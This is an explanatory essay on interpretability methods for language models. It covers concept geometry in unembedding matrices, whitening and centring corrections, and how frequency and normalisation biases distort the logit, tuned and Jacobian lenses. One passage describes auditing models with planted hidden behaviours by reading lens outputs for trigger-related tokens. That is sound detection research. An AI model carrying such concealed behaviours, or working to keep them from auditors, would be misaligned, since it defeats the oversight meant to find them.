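Claims based on similarity face a larger ambiguity than the offset in the previous section. If we multiply the rows of the unembedding matrix by any invertible matrix A, and the final hidden vectors by the inverse of its transpose, every logit stays the same, but the cosines between rows can become almost anything. Any claim about angles therefore depends on the choice of A. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) generalizes this point, concluding that the claim that models represent concepts as directions is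 a family of claims that differ in which representations count as the same.

Park and colleagues want an A that makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently, such as the sex of a person in a text and the language of the text. They estimate it from the covariance of the rows:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − average γ)

γ(y) is the original row for token y and g(y) is the new one. This operation is called whitening. It centres the rows, then stretches or shrinks the space until the rows have the same variance in every direction and no two coordinates are correlated. The dot product of two new rows is the "causal inner product". In terms of the original rows, it is

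(γ(y) − average γ)ᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ (γ(z) − average γ)

Park and colleagues define a vector ℓ for "animal" that, when added to the hidden vector, should make animal words more likely without changing the odds between "cat" and "dog". Adding ℓ multiplies those odds by exp(ℓ · (g(cat) − g(dog))), so ℓ must have the same dot product with every animal word. Its dot product with all other words should be 0. They set the length of ℓ so that its squared length equals its dot product with an animal word.

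Hierarchies then produce right angles between vectors. The vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the difference between "mammal" and "animal", and to the difference between "mammal" and "bird", because moving towards "animal" should not favour one kind of animal over another. The vectors for "mammal", "bird", "fish" and "reptile" form the corners of a simplex, the family of shapes that includes triangles and tetrahedra.

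To test this, Park and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They selected 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts, each with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Google's Gemma-2B, and fitted a vector to some of each concept's words. The held-out words from each concept had projections near 1, as predicted, and random words had projections near 0. When they shuffled the unembedding rows among the tokens, the held-out words' projections were no longer near 1.

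In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the same code on categories that should not have this structure. One set contained emotions, where they expected "joy" and "sadness" to point in opposite directions. Another contained five nonsense categories, each with about 100 unrelated objects. They also replaced Gemma's matrix with an untrained random one. The plots showed similar right angles and simplices in every case.

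Four points form a tetrahedron, the three-dimensional simplex, unless they lie in one plane, and random points in 2,048 dimensions almost never do. Finding that four concept vectors form a tetrahedron therefore gives no information about the concepts.

Golechha and colleagues give two arguments for expecting right angles. Random vectors are nearly perpendicular when the number of dimensions d is large, since their cosines have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d. Whitening also pushes real rows towards being perpendicular. After whitening, the average squared dot product between rows and the average squared length are both exactly d. If the rows have similar lengths, the typical size of a cosine is therefore 1/√d, regardless of the original matrix. In Gemma-2B this is 0.022. Particular rows can still be close to each other, but whitening guarantees that most pairs are almost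 perpendicular.

Near-perpendicular vectors can't fully explain the right angle between a parent concept and the step to its child, though. If the vectors for "animal" and "mammal" were perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between "animal" and "mammal minus animal" would be −0.71, while the theory predicts 0.

An example from Golechha and colleagues shows what it is. Take six tokens, a to f, with perpendicular vectors of length 1. Invent a category "blegg" that contains a, b and c, and a subcategory "lant" that contains only a. The blegg vector is the average (a + b + c)/3, and the lant vector is a. Then:

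- the dot product of blegg and lant is 1/3
- the squared length of blegg is also 1/3
- so the dot product of blegg with "lant minus blegg" is 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

(Golechha and colleagues write the blegg vector as a sum, which would give −2 here, but Park and colleagues' rule for lengths requires the average.) The right angle appears even though the categories are meaningless. It arises because the subcategory's tokens also belong to the category, and the fitting procedure looks for a category vector that has the same dot product with all of them.

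In a reply on the forum LessWrong, Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and described new ones. With random parent concepts, the cosines were not zero, which confirms that high dimension alone isn't enough to produce right angles. With shuffled rows, which keep the overlap between parent and child but destroy the meaning, the right angles remained. Park then removed the overlap by fitting parent and child to separate sets of words, and the right angles disappeared for the shuffled rows but not for the real ones. Park also disputed the emotion plot because it did not include a fitted vector for "joy". With both vectors fitted, "joy" and "sadness" had a cosine of 0.22, so they were not perpendicular, but they were even further from the opposite directions that Golechha and colleagues expected.

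The version with separate words matters most, and it favours Park, but it could still mislead. Park and colleagues added plurals and both capitalised and lower-case forms of each word to their lists. Shravan found that, in input embeddings, about two thirds of a word's five nearest neighbours were the same word with different capitals, spacing or punctuation, after he excluded word families that distorted the measure. This probably applies to Gemma's output rows too, since its input and output matrices are tied. If "Dog" is used to fit one vector and "dog" to fit the other, the two sets still effectively overlap. Shuffling wouldn't reveal this, because it also separates "Dog" from "dog". Keeping all forms of a word on the same side of the split would remove the problem.

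If the right angles also survive that test, they would be a real property of the unembedding matrix, but what the network computes with it would remain an open question. Park and colleagues say explicitly that they do not address the model's internal structure. Their method also works only for single-token concepts, as *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out, so it can't place Babe Ruth among the baseball players.

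### The same geometry from word counts

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) offers an explanation that does not depend on the transformer. Words that are close in WordNet's hierarchy tend to appear near each other in text. For a small tree of organisms, Nava and Wyart fitted a curve in which each step along the tree multiplies their measure of co-occurrence by about 0.29. "Bird" and "fish" are two steps apart and "bird" and "flower" are four, so the curve gives the first pair a value about 12 times as high.

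Word2vec, a much older and simpler method than a language model, produces word vectors that are approximately the main patterns in a table of word co-occurrence values. Nava and Wyart prove what these patterns look like if the values depend only on the distance between words in a symmetrical tree. Swapping the two branches under any word leaves the table unchanged, so each pattern can either treat them alike or give them opposite signs. The strongest pattern varies only with how general a word is. Of the patterns that separate branches, the strongest splits the tree at the top, for example into animals and plants, and weaker ones split it further, for example dividing animals into birds and fish.

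Nava and Wyart found these splits in word2vec vectors and, to a striking degree, in Gemma-2B's unembedding matrix. Because word2vec has no layers or attention, inheritance is the simplest explanation for a hierarchy in the unembedding matrix, though the theory does not rule out that the layers also use the hierarchy.

Frequency also predicts some structure beyond the unembedding matrix. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied factual relations, such as that between a country and its capital. For some relations, a single linear map takes the model's hidden vector for the subject to one that yields the right object. Such maps consistently appeared once a relation's subjects and objects had occurred together about 1,000 times in the training data for OLMo-7B, or about 2,000 times for GPT-J, no matter when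 in training this happened. A regression on the quality of the maps could estimate how often a term appeared in a model's training data, even for a different model with different training data.

This is a correlation, and models also recall frequent facts most accurately, so the maps could reflect knowledge that the layers compute. The correlation still affects comparisons. If one relation looks linear and another doesn't, the first may just have appeared more often in the training data, so a fair comparison would match the two for frequency.

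### What each correction removes

Researchers usually correct similarities by centring the vectors, removing the directions in which they vary most, or whitening. These corrections behave differently on the four tokens from the earlier toy example. The table gives cosines for the original rows and after each correction.

| | "cat" and "dog" | "cat" and "Rome" |
|---|---|---|
| Original rows | 1.00 | −0.16 |
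| Centred | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Centred, top direction removed | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| Whitened | −0.28 | −0.17 |

Centring removes the shared offset. Doing this to the unembedding matrix leaves the predictions unchanged, but doing it to hidden vectors may not, because later layers may use the average. Centring also makes the vectors sum to zero, so if there are only two clusters, they end up opposite each other. The cosine of −1.00 between "cat" and "Rome" therefore reflects the small vocabulary and would change if we added a third group of words.

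Removing the top few directions after centring goes back to Mu and Viswanath (2018), who argued that in word embeddings these directions encode frequency more than meaning. They reported better results on language tasks after removing them. The correction works if the top directions contain only what the researcher wants to remove. In the toy example, the top direction is the difference between animals and cities, so removing it leaves only tiny differences within each pair, and "cat" now matches "Rome". Removing top directions from real matrices carries a similar risk, because the strongest patterns in Nava and Wyart's theory are the broadest categories. The correction also leaves some traces of frequency, since Wu and colleagues found directions that strongly affect common tokens at both ends of the spectrum.

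Standardising each coordinate is a milder option that handles rogue dimensions well, but it can't correct a dominant direction spread over many coordinates, since each of those coordinates may have an ordinary variance.

Whitening removes every difference in variance, including those that carry meaning. It shrinks the directions in which rows differ most and magnifies the directions in which they hardly differ. In the toy example, "cat" and "dog" differ by only 0.1 in each coordinate, but whitening enlarges this so much that "cat" ends up slightly closer to "Rome" than to "dog". This is an extreme case, with only four tokens in two dimensions. Xu's results suggest that in real models the magnified directions carry many of the distinctions between common words, but whitening also magnifies the noise in those directions by the same factor.

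Whitening makes most pairs of rows nearly perpendicular regardless of meaning, so a right angle between two whitened rows is weak evidence that the model represents the two concepts separately. A cosine far above 1/√d is stronger evidence that the concepts are related in the model, provided the two tokens are not just spellings of the same word.

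## What the logit lens adds to what it reads

The logit lens scores tokens with dot products, so row length and very large coordinates can distort its readings just as they distort similarities. It also adds its own errors, because it puts vectors from the middle of the model through two steps that the model applies only at the end. Comparing two texts can cancel the errors that are the same for every text, but not those that change with the text.

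### The layers it leaves out

The logit lens reads a vector as if the later layers added nothing to it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), which examines a chess-playing transformer, treats this as equivalent to setting the output of every later attention and feed-forward layer to zero. The two are equivalent if the network does not normalise the residual stream itself between layers, and most language models do not. The chess network normalises the stream after every addition, so it required a modified lens.

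Setting the later layers' contribution to zero can distort the lens's output. Belrose and colleagues point out that these layers may add something far from zero on average, and that the model may rely on that average as a constant. In the toy model from the first section, suppose the later layers add (−1.5, 0) whatever the text. The vector (0.3, 1) then becomes (−1.2, 1), which gives "Paris" a score of 2.90 and "cat" a score of 0.80. The lens leaves out this shift and decodes (0.3, 1) directly, so it ranks "cat" first.

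When Belrose and colleagues deleted the layers of Pythia-6.9B one at a time, only the loss of the first layer did serious damage. This suggests that each later layer matters little on its own, but the logit lens removes all the later layers together, and many small additions in the same direction can add up to a large one.

### How far the average reading is off

In 2023, Belrose and colleagues measured the size of the error. They averaged the model's final probabilities over many positions in ordinary text, which gives an average probability p(v) for each token v. They did the same with the lens's probabilities at a given layer to get q(v). The bias of the lens is the KL divergence between the two, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

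bias = Σ_v p(v) log₂ (p(v) / q(v))

The bias is 0 if the two averages agree. Each additional bit of bias halves the lens's token probabilities relative to the model's, on a geometric average weighted by p.

For GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model from 2021, the bias was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers, so the lens typically gave tokens probabilities 16 to 32 times too low. By contrast, the average final predictions of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B differed by only 0.0068 bits, a factor of about 1.005, even though Pythia-12B has 75 times as many parameters.

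GPT-Neo is an unfavourable case for the logit lens. Nostalgebraist had already found that the plain lens failed on it and devised a variant that keeps the model's last layer. Belrose and colleagues used that variant for this measurement, and it was still heavily biased. They think the plain lens works reasonably well for GPT-2.

The measure also does not account for context. A lens that always returned p would have a bias of 0 but be useless, and a large constant error would not necessarily stop a lens from showing every difference between two texts.

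The bias is most misleading when the lens is used to describe how a model's prediction changes from layer to layer. Belrose and colleagues argue that a rational agent's beliefs should not change in a predictable direction. If the lens gives "the" too low a probability at layer 10 for nearly every text, that probability will rise in the later layers for nearly every text, and at least part of the rise comes from the lens becoming more accurate.

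The logit lens can be biased towards or away from common words, depending on the model and the layer, so researchers have to measure the bias in each case. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* found early guesses of frequent tokens using a tuned lens, which adds a learned correction for each layer. When the paper applied the plain logit lens to Pythia-6.9B, frequent tokens got far too little probability in early layers. Most of the top guesses there came from outside the 1,000 most frequent tokens. A lens that picked almost at random would give a similar result, because tens of thousands of tokens fall outside the top 1,000. Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, found the opposite pattern in the middle layers of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, where the lens returned words like "not" and "more" for quite different prompts.

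### When the top token is the input

The lens fails more obviously in BLOOM-560M and OPT-125M. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers, its top token was often the token the model had just read. After "She poured the milk", for example, it would give "milk" as the next word. *interpreting GPT* reports that in GPT-2's early layers, the lens almost never gave the input token.

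Weight tying makes the lens more likely to echo the input token, because the embedding that remains in the residual stream is also that token's row in the unembedding matrix. But GPT-2 ties its matrices too, so tying alone doesn't produce the echo. The models must also differ in how early their layers cancel or outweigh the embedding.

Even in GPT-2, some trace of the input token remained, and it often ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of 50,257 tokens. The rare word "plasma" stayed particularly high in a text that repeated it later. The ranks of three commas in one passage changed very differently across layers, so the context affects how much of an input token remains.

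The logit lens inherits the echo from the vector it reads, which does contain the input token. It is a mistake to report that token as the model's prediction of the next one.

### A constant from the normalisation

In models such as GPT-2 and Pythia, the final normalisation is a LayerNorm, which subtracts the average coordinate and divides by the coordinates' standard deviation σ before it applies the gains g and the bias b. The lens's score for a token with row w_t is then

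with the bias: w_t · (g ⊙ (h − mean(h)) / σ(h)) + w_t · b
without the bias: w_t · (g ⊙ (h − mean(h)) / σ(h))

where ⊙ means multiplying matching coordinates. The term w_t · b is the fixed amount per token described in the first section, and every reading at every layer includes it. An extreme case shows the effect. If all the coordinates of h are equal, subtracting their average leaves zero, and the reading consists entirely of the constant. A researcher would still get a ranked list of tokens, from a vector that contains no information about the text.

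In GPT-2, the constant reflects word frequency. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (Kobayashi et al., 2023) found that biases in the output step of BERT and GPT-2 models play a significant role in matching the models' predictions to how often words occur in a corpus. The effect resembles logit adjustment, a technique that shifts each category's score according to how common the category is and is used for data with many rare categories.

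The bias should be kept when the question is what the model would predict if it stopped at layer 10, because the model would add it. But it isn't part of the layer 10 vector, so a researcher who wants to know what that vector contains should drop it. Dropping it can change how the tokens rank. In GPT-2, common words at the top of an early layer's ranking are weak evidence about the vector unless they stay there without the bias.

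Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 avoid the problem because they use RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation with no bias. But the average of the vectors at any one layer still adds a similar set of scores to each reading, and the readings still lack the average contribution of the later layers.

### Gains above 80

The gains change how much each coordinate counts, rather than adding a constant. Suppose the toy model has gains of 10 and 1, and the lens reads the vector (−0.2, 1). Without the gains, "cat" scores highest at 1.80 and "Paris" scores lowest at 0.90. With the gains, the vector becomes (−2, 1), and "Paris" scores highest at 4.50, while "cat" scores 0.

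The gains of Gemma-2-27B are much more uneven, and the largest exceed 80. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* tested how they affect readings of emotion vectors. Each vector is the model's average activation over stories about one emotion, minus the average over all 171 emotions. A cleaning step then removes directions along which activations also vary in neutral dialogues.

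The paper got more readable token lists when it left out the gains. At layer 31 of 46, the top token for the "guilty" vector was "guilt", and the list for "sad" included "loneliness", "depression" and "sadness". With the normalisation, "guilt" dropped out of the top five and the list for "sad" filled with word fragments. The lists for "afraid" and "surprised" began with unrelated fragments, although the one for "angry" stayed clear. The paper attributes this to the lack of a baseline in a difference between averages, since the baseline in a real activation limits the effect of large gains. It recommends the full normalisation for real activations and the plain matrix for difference vectors.

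That recommendation is sound if the question is which rows the emotion vector resembles. If the question is what the vector does to the output, the gains belong in the calculation. Suppose a researcher adds a small vector δ to a real final activation. As long as σ stays about the same, the score of token t changes by

w_t · (g ⊙ δ) / σ(h)

for an RMSNorm model like Gemma, where g is the stored gain plus 1. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses this fact to move the gains into the matrix, which gives each token an "effective readout vector" g ⊙ w_t. The untidy list is therefore closer to the vector's direct effect on the output, and the tidy one is easier to read. Neither includes what the layers after layer 31 would do with the vector. A cleaner list is not in itself evidence of a more accurate lens.

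Software can hide this choice. TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library, multiplies the gains into the unembedding matrix by default when it loads a model. The same line of code can then give a reading with or without the gains, depending on how someone loaded the weights.

### What the lens gets right

The Gemma experiment also supports the lens. For this part, the paper applied the full normalisation and recorded the rank of each emotion's own word among the 256,000 tokens. The median rank improved from about 23,700 at layer 22 to 5,400 at layer 23. Around the same layers, the cosines between the emotion vectors, which don't involve the unembedding matrix, settled into the pattern they had at layer 31. Word frequency explained only 2% to 7% of the variation in when words became readable. So the improvement at layer 23 probably reflects a change in the network.

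The paper calls the earlier layers unreadable, but the median rank there was already better than the roughly 128,000 that a random ordering would give, so the lens was picking up some signal. Part of that signal may come from the input embeddings, where the paper found much of the same emotion geometry.

Readings from late layers also tend to agree with the output. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) measured how often the lens's top three tokens included the model's final choice. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the rate reached 40% in the middle layers and approached 100% towards the end. In Kimi-Audio, it stayed at zero until layer 19 and then rose steeply. Some of this agreement is automatic, because the lens at the last layer is the model's own output step. The 40% in the middle layers is more informative, because many layers still follow.

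A stronger test is whether the lens can find something researchers put there. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) applied the lens to difference vectors from models with planted behaviours. For a behaviour about German cities, the top 100 tokens at layer 32 included 12 related to Germany, such as "Deutschland" and "GmbH". For another behaviour, about fish and poison, related words appeared when the model was doing the relevant task but not on neutral inputs. A fixed bias in the lens toward those words would have produced them in both conditions. However, the researchers knew which words to look for, and an auditor without that knowledge would have had to notice the 12 Germany-related tokens among 100.

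Interventions give the best evidence. Tuomi used lens readings to trace how Phi-2 distinguishes "The hot dog was" from "The cold dog was". The readings suggested that a feed-forward part at layer 4 detects the food at the word "dog", and that attention then moves that information to "was". To check this, Tuomi replaced single vectors in the first prompt with the corresponding vectors from the second. Before any replacement, the model gave food words a probability of 0.16.

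| Replaced vector | Early layer | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| at "dog" | 0.00 (layer 2) | 0.13 |
| at "was" | 0.16 (layer 2) | 0.00 |

The food information was needed at "dog" early on and at "was" later, as the readings had suggested. But the label "food" was incomplete. When Tuomi shifted the cold-dog vector at layer 20 along a direction for edibility, food words received only 3% of the combined probability of food and animal words. A shift along a direction for pets gave 1%, and both shifts together gave 98%. The vector had to become both more like food and less like a pet, which a list of food words doesn't show. These results come from a single pair of prompts in one model.

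### Comparing contexts instead of ranking tokens

A ranking of the whole vocabulary at a middle layer is the least reliable use of the lens. Each token has its own constant from the bias, and a long row can put a token near the top even if the vector barely points towards it. Tuomi gives an example from layer 5 of Phi-2, where "fried" headed the list at the word "dog". The squared cosine between the vector and the row for "fried" was 0.6%. With V random rows in d dimensions, the largest squared cosine that chance alone would produce is about

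2 ln(2V) / (d + 2 ln(2V))

which is 0.89% for Phi-2. "Fried" was thus no better aligned than the best of some 50,000 accidents. By layer 24, "delicious" reached 1.9% at the word "was". The formula assumes that rows spread evenly in all directions, and real rows don't, so the true threshold may well be higher.

Restricting the ranking to a few tokens helps, but not enough. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) asked models to label news as A or B and found that the top token in the middle layers was often an ordinary word. Comparing only A with B excludes those words, but if the bias favours A, the lens will still overrate A relative to B for every article.

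Comparing one token's score in two contexts cancels the bias, because w_t · b is the same in both. The arbitrary offset from the second section can still interfere. Take the toy vectors (0.3, 1) and (−0.2, 1) as two contexts. "Paris" scores 1.0 lower in the first than in the second. After we add (10, 0) to every row, which changes no prediction, it scores 4.0 higher. Centring the rows first solves this. So does a comparison of two tokens, x and y, in both contexts:

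(score of x − score of y in context 1) − (score of x − score of y in context 2) = (w_x − w_y) · (n_1 − n_2)

where n_1 and n_2 are the normalised vectors. The bias cancels in n_1 − n_2, and the offset cancels in w_x − w_y. For "cat" and "Paris", the result is 1.5 before and after the shift.

*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) shows why the second context matters. The researchers fed images to a language model and read the vectors for individual image patches. They counted how often "dog" beat "cat" on patches showing dogs, then subtracted how often it did so on patches showing cats. Under the logit lens, "dog" beat "cat" even on the cats until about layer 45. Someone who looked only at the dog pictures would have concluded that the lens recognised dogs, when it mostly favoured the word "dog" whatever the image showed. After the subtraction, the margin was weak and unstable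 until about layer 50. The test used only six images of each animal, but the bias toward "dog" was clear.

Tuomi applies the same idea to the whole vocabulary by subtracting one prompt's vector from the other's and ranking the tokens for the difference. For the hot dog and cold dog prompts, the separate readings at "was" were nearly identical lists of function words. The difference gave "delicious" and "flavor" in one direction and "grooming" and "Paw" in the other.

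This removes whatever the two prompts share, but any other differences between them remain. Writing "the" instead of "The" at the start of one prompt moved the highest-ranked food word from rank 3 to rank 12 at layer 20. Row lengths still affect the order. Tuomi also chose the published examples from several hundred readings. A word's absence from the top ranks is weak evidence that the model lacks the information. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the highest-ranked food word at "dog" was only 60th, yet a classifier trained on other nouns separated the two dogs almost perfectly.

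The comparison doesn't make the particular words trustworthy either. Tuomi repeated it on five networks that differed only in their random starting weights. All five made the distinction, but the average overlap between their top ten tokens was just 0.08.

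## The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens

The logit lens leaves out whatever the later layers would have added. Two newer lenses, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens, replace those layers with something simple. The tuned lens's replacement is trained to match the model's final predictions, while the Jacobian lens's is calculated from the network's derivatives. The two lenses often give different readings of the same vector, and token frequency affects them differently.

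### How the tuned lens works

Belrose and colleagues insert one learned step before the logit lens:

tuned lens(h_ℓ) = W_U · Norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

Each layer has its own matrix A and vector b, and the model stays frozen. The vector b accounts for the average contribution of the later layers. In the earlier toy example, where those layers always add (−1.5, 0), setting b to that value would make the lens rank "Paris" first, as the model does. The matrix A corrects for coordinates that change meaning between layers. In Pythia-12B, for example, two very large coordinates appear at layer 4, and the pattern of variation drifts from layer to layer even when those two are excluded.

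Training adjusts A and b to minimise the average of KL(p ‖ q) over the positions in a large sample of text, where p is the model's final probability distribution at a position and q is the lens's. The logit lens's bias was measured with the same divergence, but it was calculated once, on the averaged distributions, instead of at each position.

The lens is trained to match the model's own prediction rather than the actual next word, because otherwise it could learn patterns in language that the model hasn't learned. The matrix A starts as the identity, so the lens begins as a plain logit lens. After 250 training steps, its predictions were better and much less biased than the logit lens's.

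Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the lens relies on the same directions as the model. They searched for the direction whose removal changes the lens's output most, then for the next such direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. Removing a direction means setting the vector's component along it to its average. They then removed the same directions from the model's activations. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, the directions with the largest effects on the lens's output also tended to have the largest effects on the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model.

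A second test, in Pythia-160M, replaced the vector's components along the ten most important directions with values from another text, then compared the resulting changes in the lens's output and the model's output. These changes agreed better in later layers, and at every layer they agreed somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

These are good tests of A, but they don't measure much about b, which is the same before and after the intervention. They also don't depend on how strongly the lens responds, because one uses ranks and the other adjusts for size. If most of a reading comes from b, the lens could pass both tests and still give a reader hardly any information about the text.

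### The best guess without any information

Suppose a layer contains nothing that A can use. The lens then has to give the same distribution q for every text, and we can work out which q training will choose. Write p_x for the model's final distribution on text x, and p̄ for the average of these distributions over all texts. Since log(p_x / q) = log(p_x / p̄) + log(p̄ / q), the training loss splits into two parts:

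average of KL(p_x ‖ q) = average of KL(p_x ‖ p̄) + KL(p̄ ‖ q)

The first part does not contain q, so training can't change it. The second part is zero if q equals p̄ and positive otherwise. The best constant lens therefore outputs the average of the model's final distributions. In a well-trained model, that average is close to the unigram distribution, which is how often each token occurs.

The second part is the bias measure that Belrose and colleagues used. A lens whose output does not depend on the text can therefore get a perfect score of 0, so low bias is no evidence that a lens has extracted any information from the layer.

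The tuned lens can come close to this solution in practice. If b is much longer than A h, normalisation shrinks the text's contribution to almost nothing. A vector that produces roughly the right scores should also exist, because Cho and colleagues found that a linear function of the unembedding rows accounts for most of the variation in tokens' average log-probability.

An example with three tokens shows how such a lens would mislead a reader.

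| | "the" | "milk" | "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's final prediction, text 1 | 40% | 55% | 5% |
| Model's final prediction, text 2 | 40% | 5% | 55% |
| Best constant lens, both texts | 40% | 30% | 30% |

On average, the lens gives every token exactly the right probability. But its top token is "the" for both texts, while "the" is never the model's top token. Anyone who counted top tokens would find that "the" ranks first 100% of the time at this layer and 0% of the time at the output, and might conclude that the model first predicts "the" and then switches to another token.

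### Guess, then refine

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* counts top tokens in this way. The researchers cut off Wikipedia passages at random points and applied published tuned lenses to GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of the top guesses at the first layer but only about a third of the final predictions. Those ten tokens make up about a quarter of the text. The other models showed a similar trend. The paper bases its "guess-then-refine" account on these results.

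The constant lens would produce the same kind of gap. To rule out this explanation, the researchers compare each token's average probability under the tuned lens with its average probability at the model's output in an appendix. The two match closely in Pythia-6.9B, even in early layers, so they conclude that the tuned lens does not favour common tokens.

This check is inconclusive because training makes the lens match the average probabilities even when it has no other information to use. In the table above, the averages match perfectly, but every top token is wrong. The check does rule out a cruder error, in which the lens inflates common tokens beyond their real frequency.

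The researchers also point out that every layer's lens is trained with the same loss, yet common tokens dominate only in early layers. They take this as a sign that the pattern comes from the layers. But the constant-lens account also predicts this pattern, because a lens should default to the average only where it can't extract anything better.

Their most direct test was to retrain the lens after cutting the contribution of "the" to the loss by a factor of 1,000. "The" remained the second most common top guess in early layers. How much this shows depends on how the cut was made. If it shrank the term for "the" inside every KL sum, the best possible lens would give "the" about 1,000 times less weight at every layer, whether or not the layer contains information about it. The survival of "the" would then mainly show that training stopped well short of the optimum. One reason could be that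 common tokens' unembedding rows share a direction, so raising the logits of other common tokens also raises the logit of "the". If the cut instead removed positions where "the" comes next, the model's predictions at the remaining positions would still give "the" substantial probability, and a lens with the same output for every input would still rank it highly.

However, the lens can't be entirely constant. A constant lens would return the same token every time, but about a quarter of the first-layer guesses in Pythia-6.9B came from outside the ten most frequent tokens. About 20% of the first-layer guesses from the top ten also matched the model's final prediction. A single fixed token could match at that rate only if it made up a fifth of all final predictions, but the top ten together make up only a third.

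So some information about the text gets through. Much of it is probably the identity of the current token, which the residual stream still contains almost unchanged after one layer. A linear map can learn from that alone that "the" often follows "of". This would be inheritance, and the lens, rather than the network, may be making the connection between the two words.

The same problem also affects the paper's finding that models settle on function words at earlier layers than content words. In both Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, when the final prediction was a determiner such as "the", it first reached the top of the lens's ranking around layer 5. Nouns, verbs and adjectives reached it closer to layer 20. But a lens that returns "the" by default will appear to have found the answer early whenever the answer is "the". The results on facts are harder to explain through overall frequency. In three-token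 answers such as "New York City", the first token reached the top around layer 27 of Pythia-6.9B, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. The likely confound here is the preceding token, since "City" often follows "York" whatever the question was.

In one of the paper's experiments, which didn't use the lens, the researchers took the vector at the last position of a sentiment question, where the answer is "positive" or "negative", and put it into the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. When they did this in early layers, the model still answered A, B, C or D. In later layers, it answered "positive" or "negative". The switch came at about the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options at the top, except in Llama 3 8B. This is good evidence that the lens tracks something real in the middle layers. The experiment isn't evidence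 about the common words in the first few layers, because nobody removed the push towards those words to see whether later predictions got worse.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* adds evidence from a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues fitted a tuned lens to it and examined A and b separately. Over the first third of the layers, A was effectively still the identity matrix, and deleting b almost eliminated the difference between the tuned lens's predictions and the logit lens's. Almost all of the tuned lens's advantage in those layers therefore came from b, which is the same for every text.

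They describe this as the lens ignoring its input. That is a slight overstatement, because the activation still enters the sum as it does in the logit lens, and only the improvement over the logit lens doesn't depend on the input. The matrix A could also have stayed at its starting point because of how long they trained it. Still, the derivation predicts this pattern, which makes similar readings of other models' early layers doubtful until someone repeats the test on them. That would be easy for Pythia-6.9B, because the lens's weights are public.

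The guess-then-refine work safely establishes only that, in early layers, a linear map recovers little about the next token beyond what general token frequency and the current token provide. We still don't know whether the model itself makes a guess in those layers.

### How the Jacobian lens works

The Jacobian lens is based on how the final layer changes when we nudge a vector in the middle of the model. It is not trained to predict anything. Gurnee and colleagues build it as follows.

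1. Run the model on a text and choose a layer ℓ and a position t.
2. Calculate how a tiny change to each coordinate of h_ℓ at that position would change each coordinate of the final vector, both at the same position and at every later one. The resulting table of derivatives is a Jacobian matrix.
3. Average these matrices over positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. This gives one matrix, J_ℓ, for each layer.
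4. Multiply an activation by J_ℓ and apply the usual output step.

In symbols,

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over texts and positions, with t′ ≥ t

Jacobian lens(h_ℓ) = W_U · Norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. (For Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues take the derivatives at the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes added noise.)

Suppose the later layers of the toy model swap a vector's two coordinates, so that (1, −1.2) becomes (−1.2, 1). The logit lens decodes (1, −1.2) without the swap and ranks "dog" first. The Jacobian is the matrix that swaps the coordinates, so the Jacobian lens corrects this by decoding (−1.2, 1), and it ranks "Paris" first, as the model does.

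Suppose the later layers also add (1.5, 0) to every vector. The model ends up with (0.3, 1) and ranks "cat" first. But the derivative of a constant is zero, so the Jacobian lens still returns "Paris". The lens has no equivalent of b, so it is worse at predicting the output and can't learn to fall back on the unigram distribution.

Token frequency can still affect the Jacobian lens in other ways. The lens uses the same unembedding rows and final normalisation as the logit lens, including any bias in the normalisation, and the average activation at a layer adds a similar set of scores to each reading. The lens also inherits the arbitrary offset in the unembedding rows. Its direction for a token is that token's row of W_U J_ℓ, so adding a vector c to every row of W_U adds J_ℓᵀc to every lens direction. This doesn't change the ranking of tokens for a given activation, but it changes the directions,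 and so would change the result of removing one of them from the network. Reports of such experiments should state whether the rows of W_U were centred.

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, uses the difference between correlation and cause to explain why derivatives would work better than a trained map. A trained map learns what the final layer usually contains when the model represents basketball, including related ideas that later layers have yet to compute. A derivative measures which outputs would become more likely if the model represented basketball very slightly more strongly. The review argues that such a small change does not trigger the processing that produces those related ideas.

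That last step seems too strong. If slightly more "Mars" makes "red" slightly more likely, the derivative on that text includes the effect. Averaging over the 1,000 texts weakens the effect, because a thought about Mars leads to a statement about its colour in few of them, while a concept can lead the model to say the concept's name in many. Gurnee and colleagues also treat the averaging as the key step.

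### What each lens is good at

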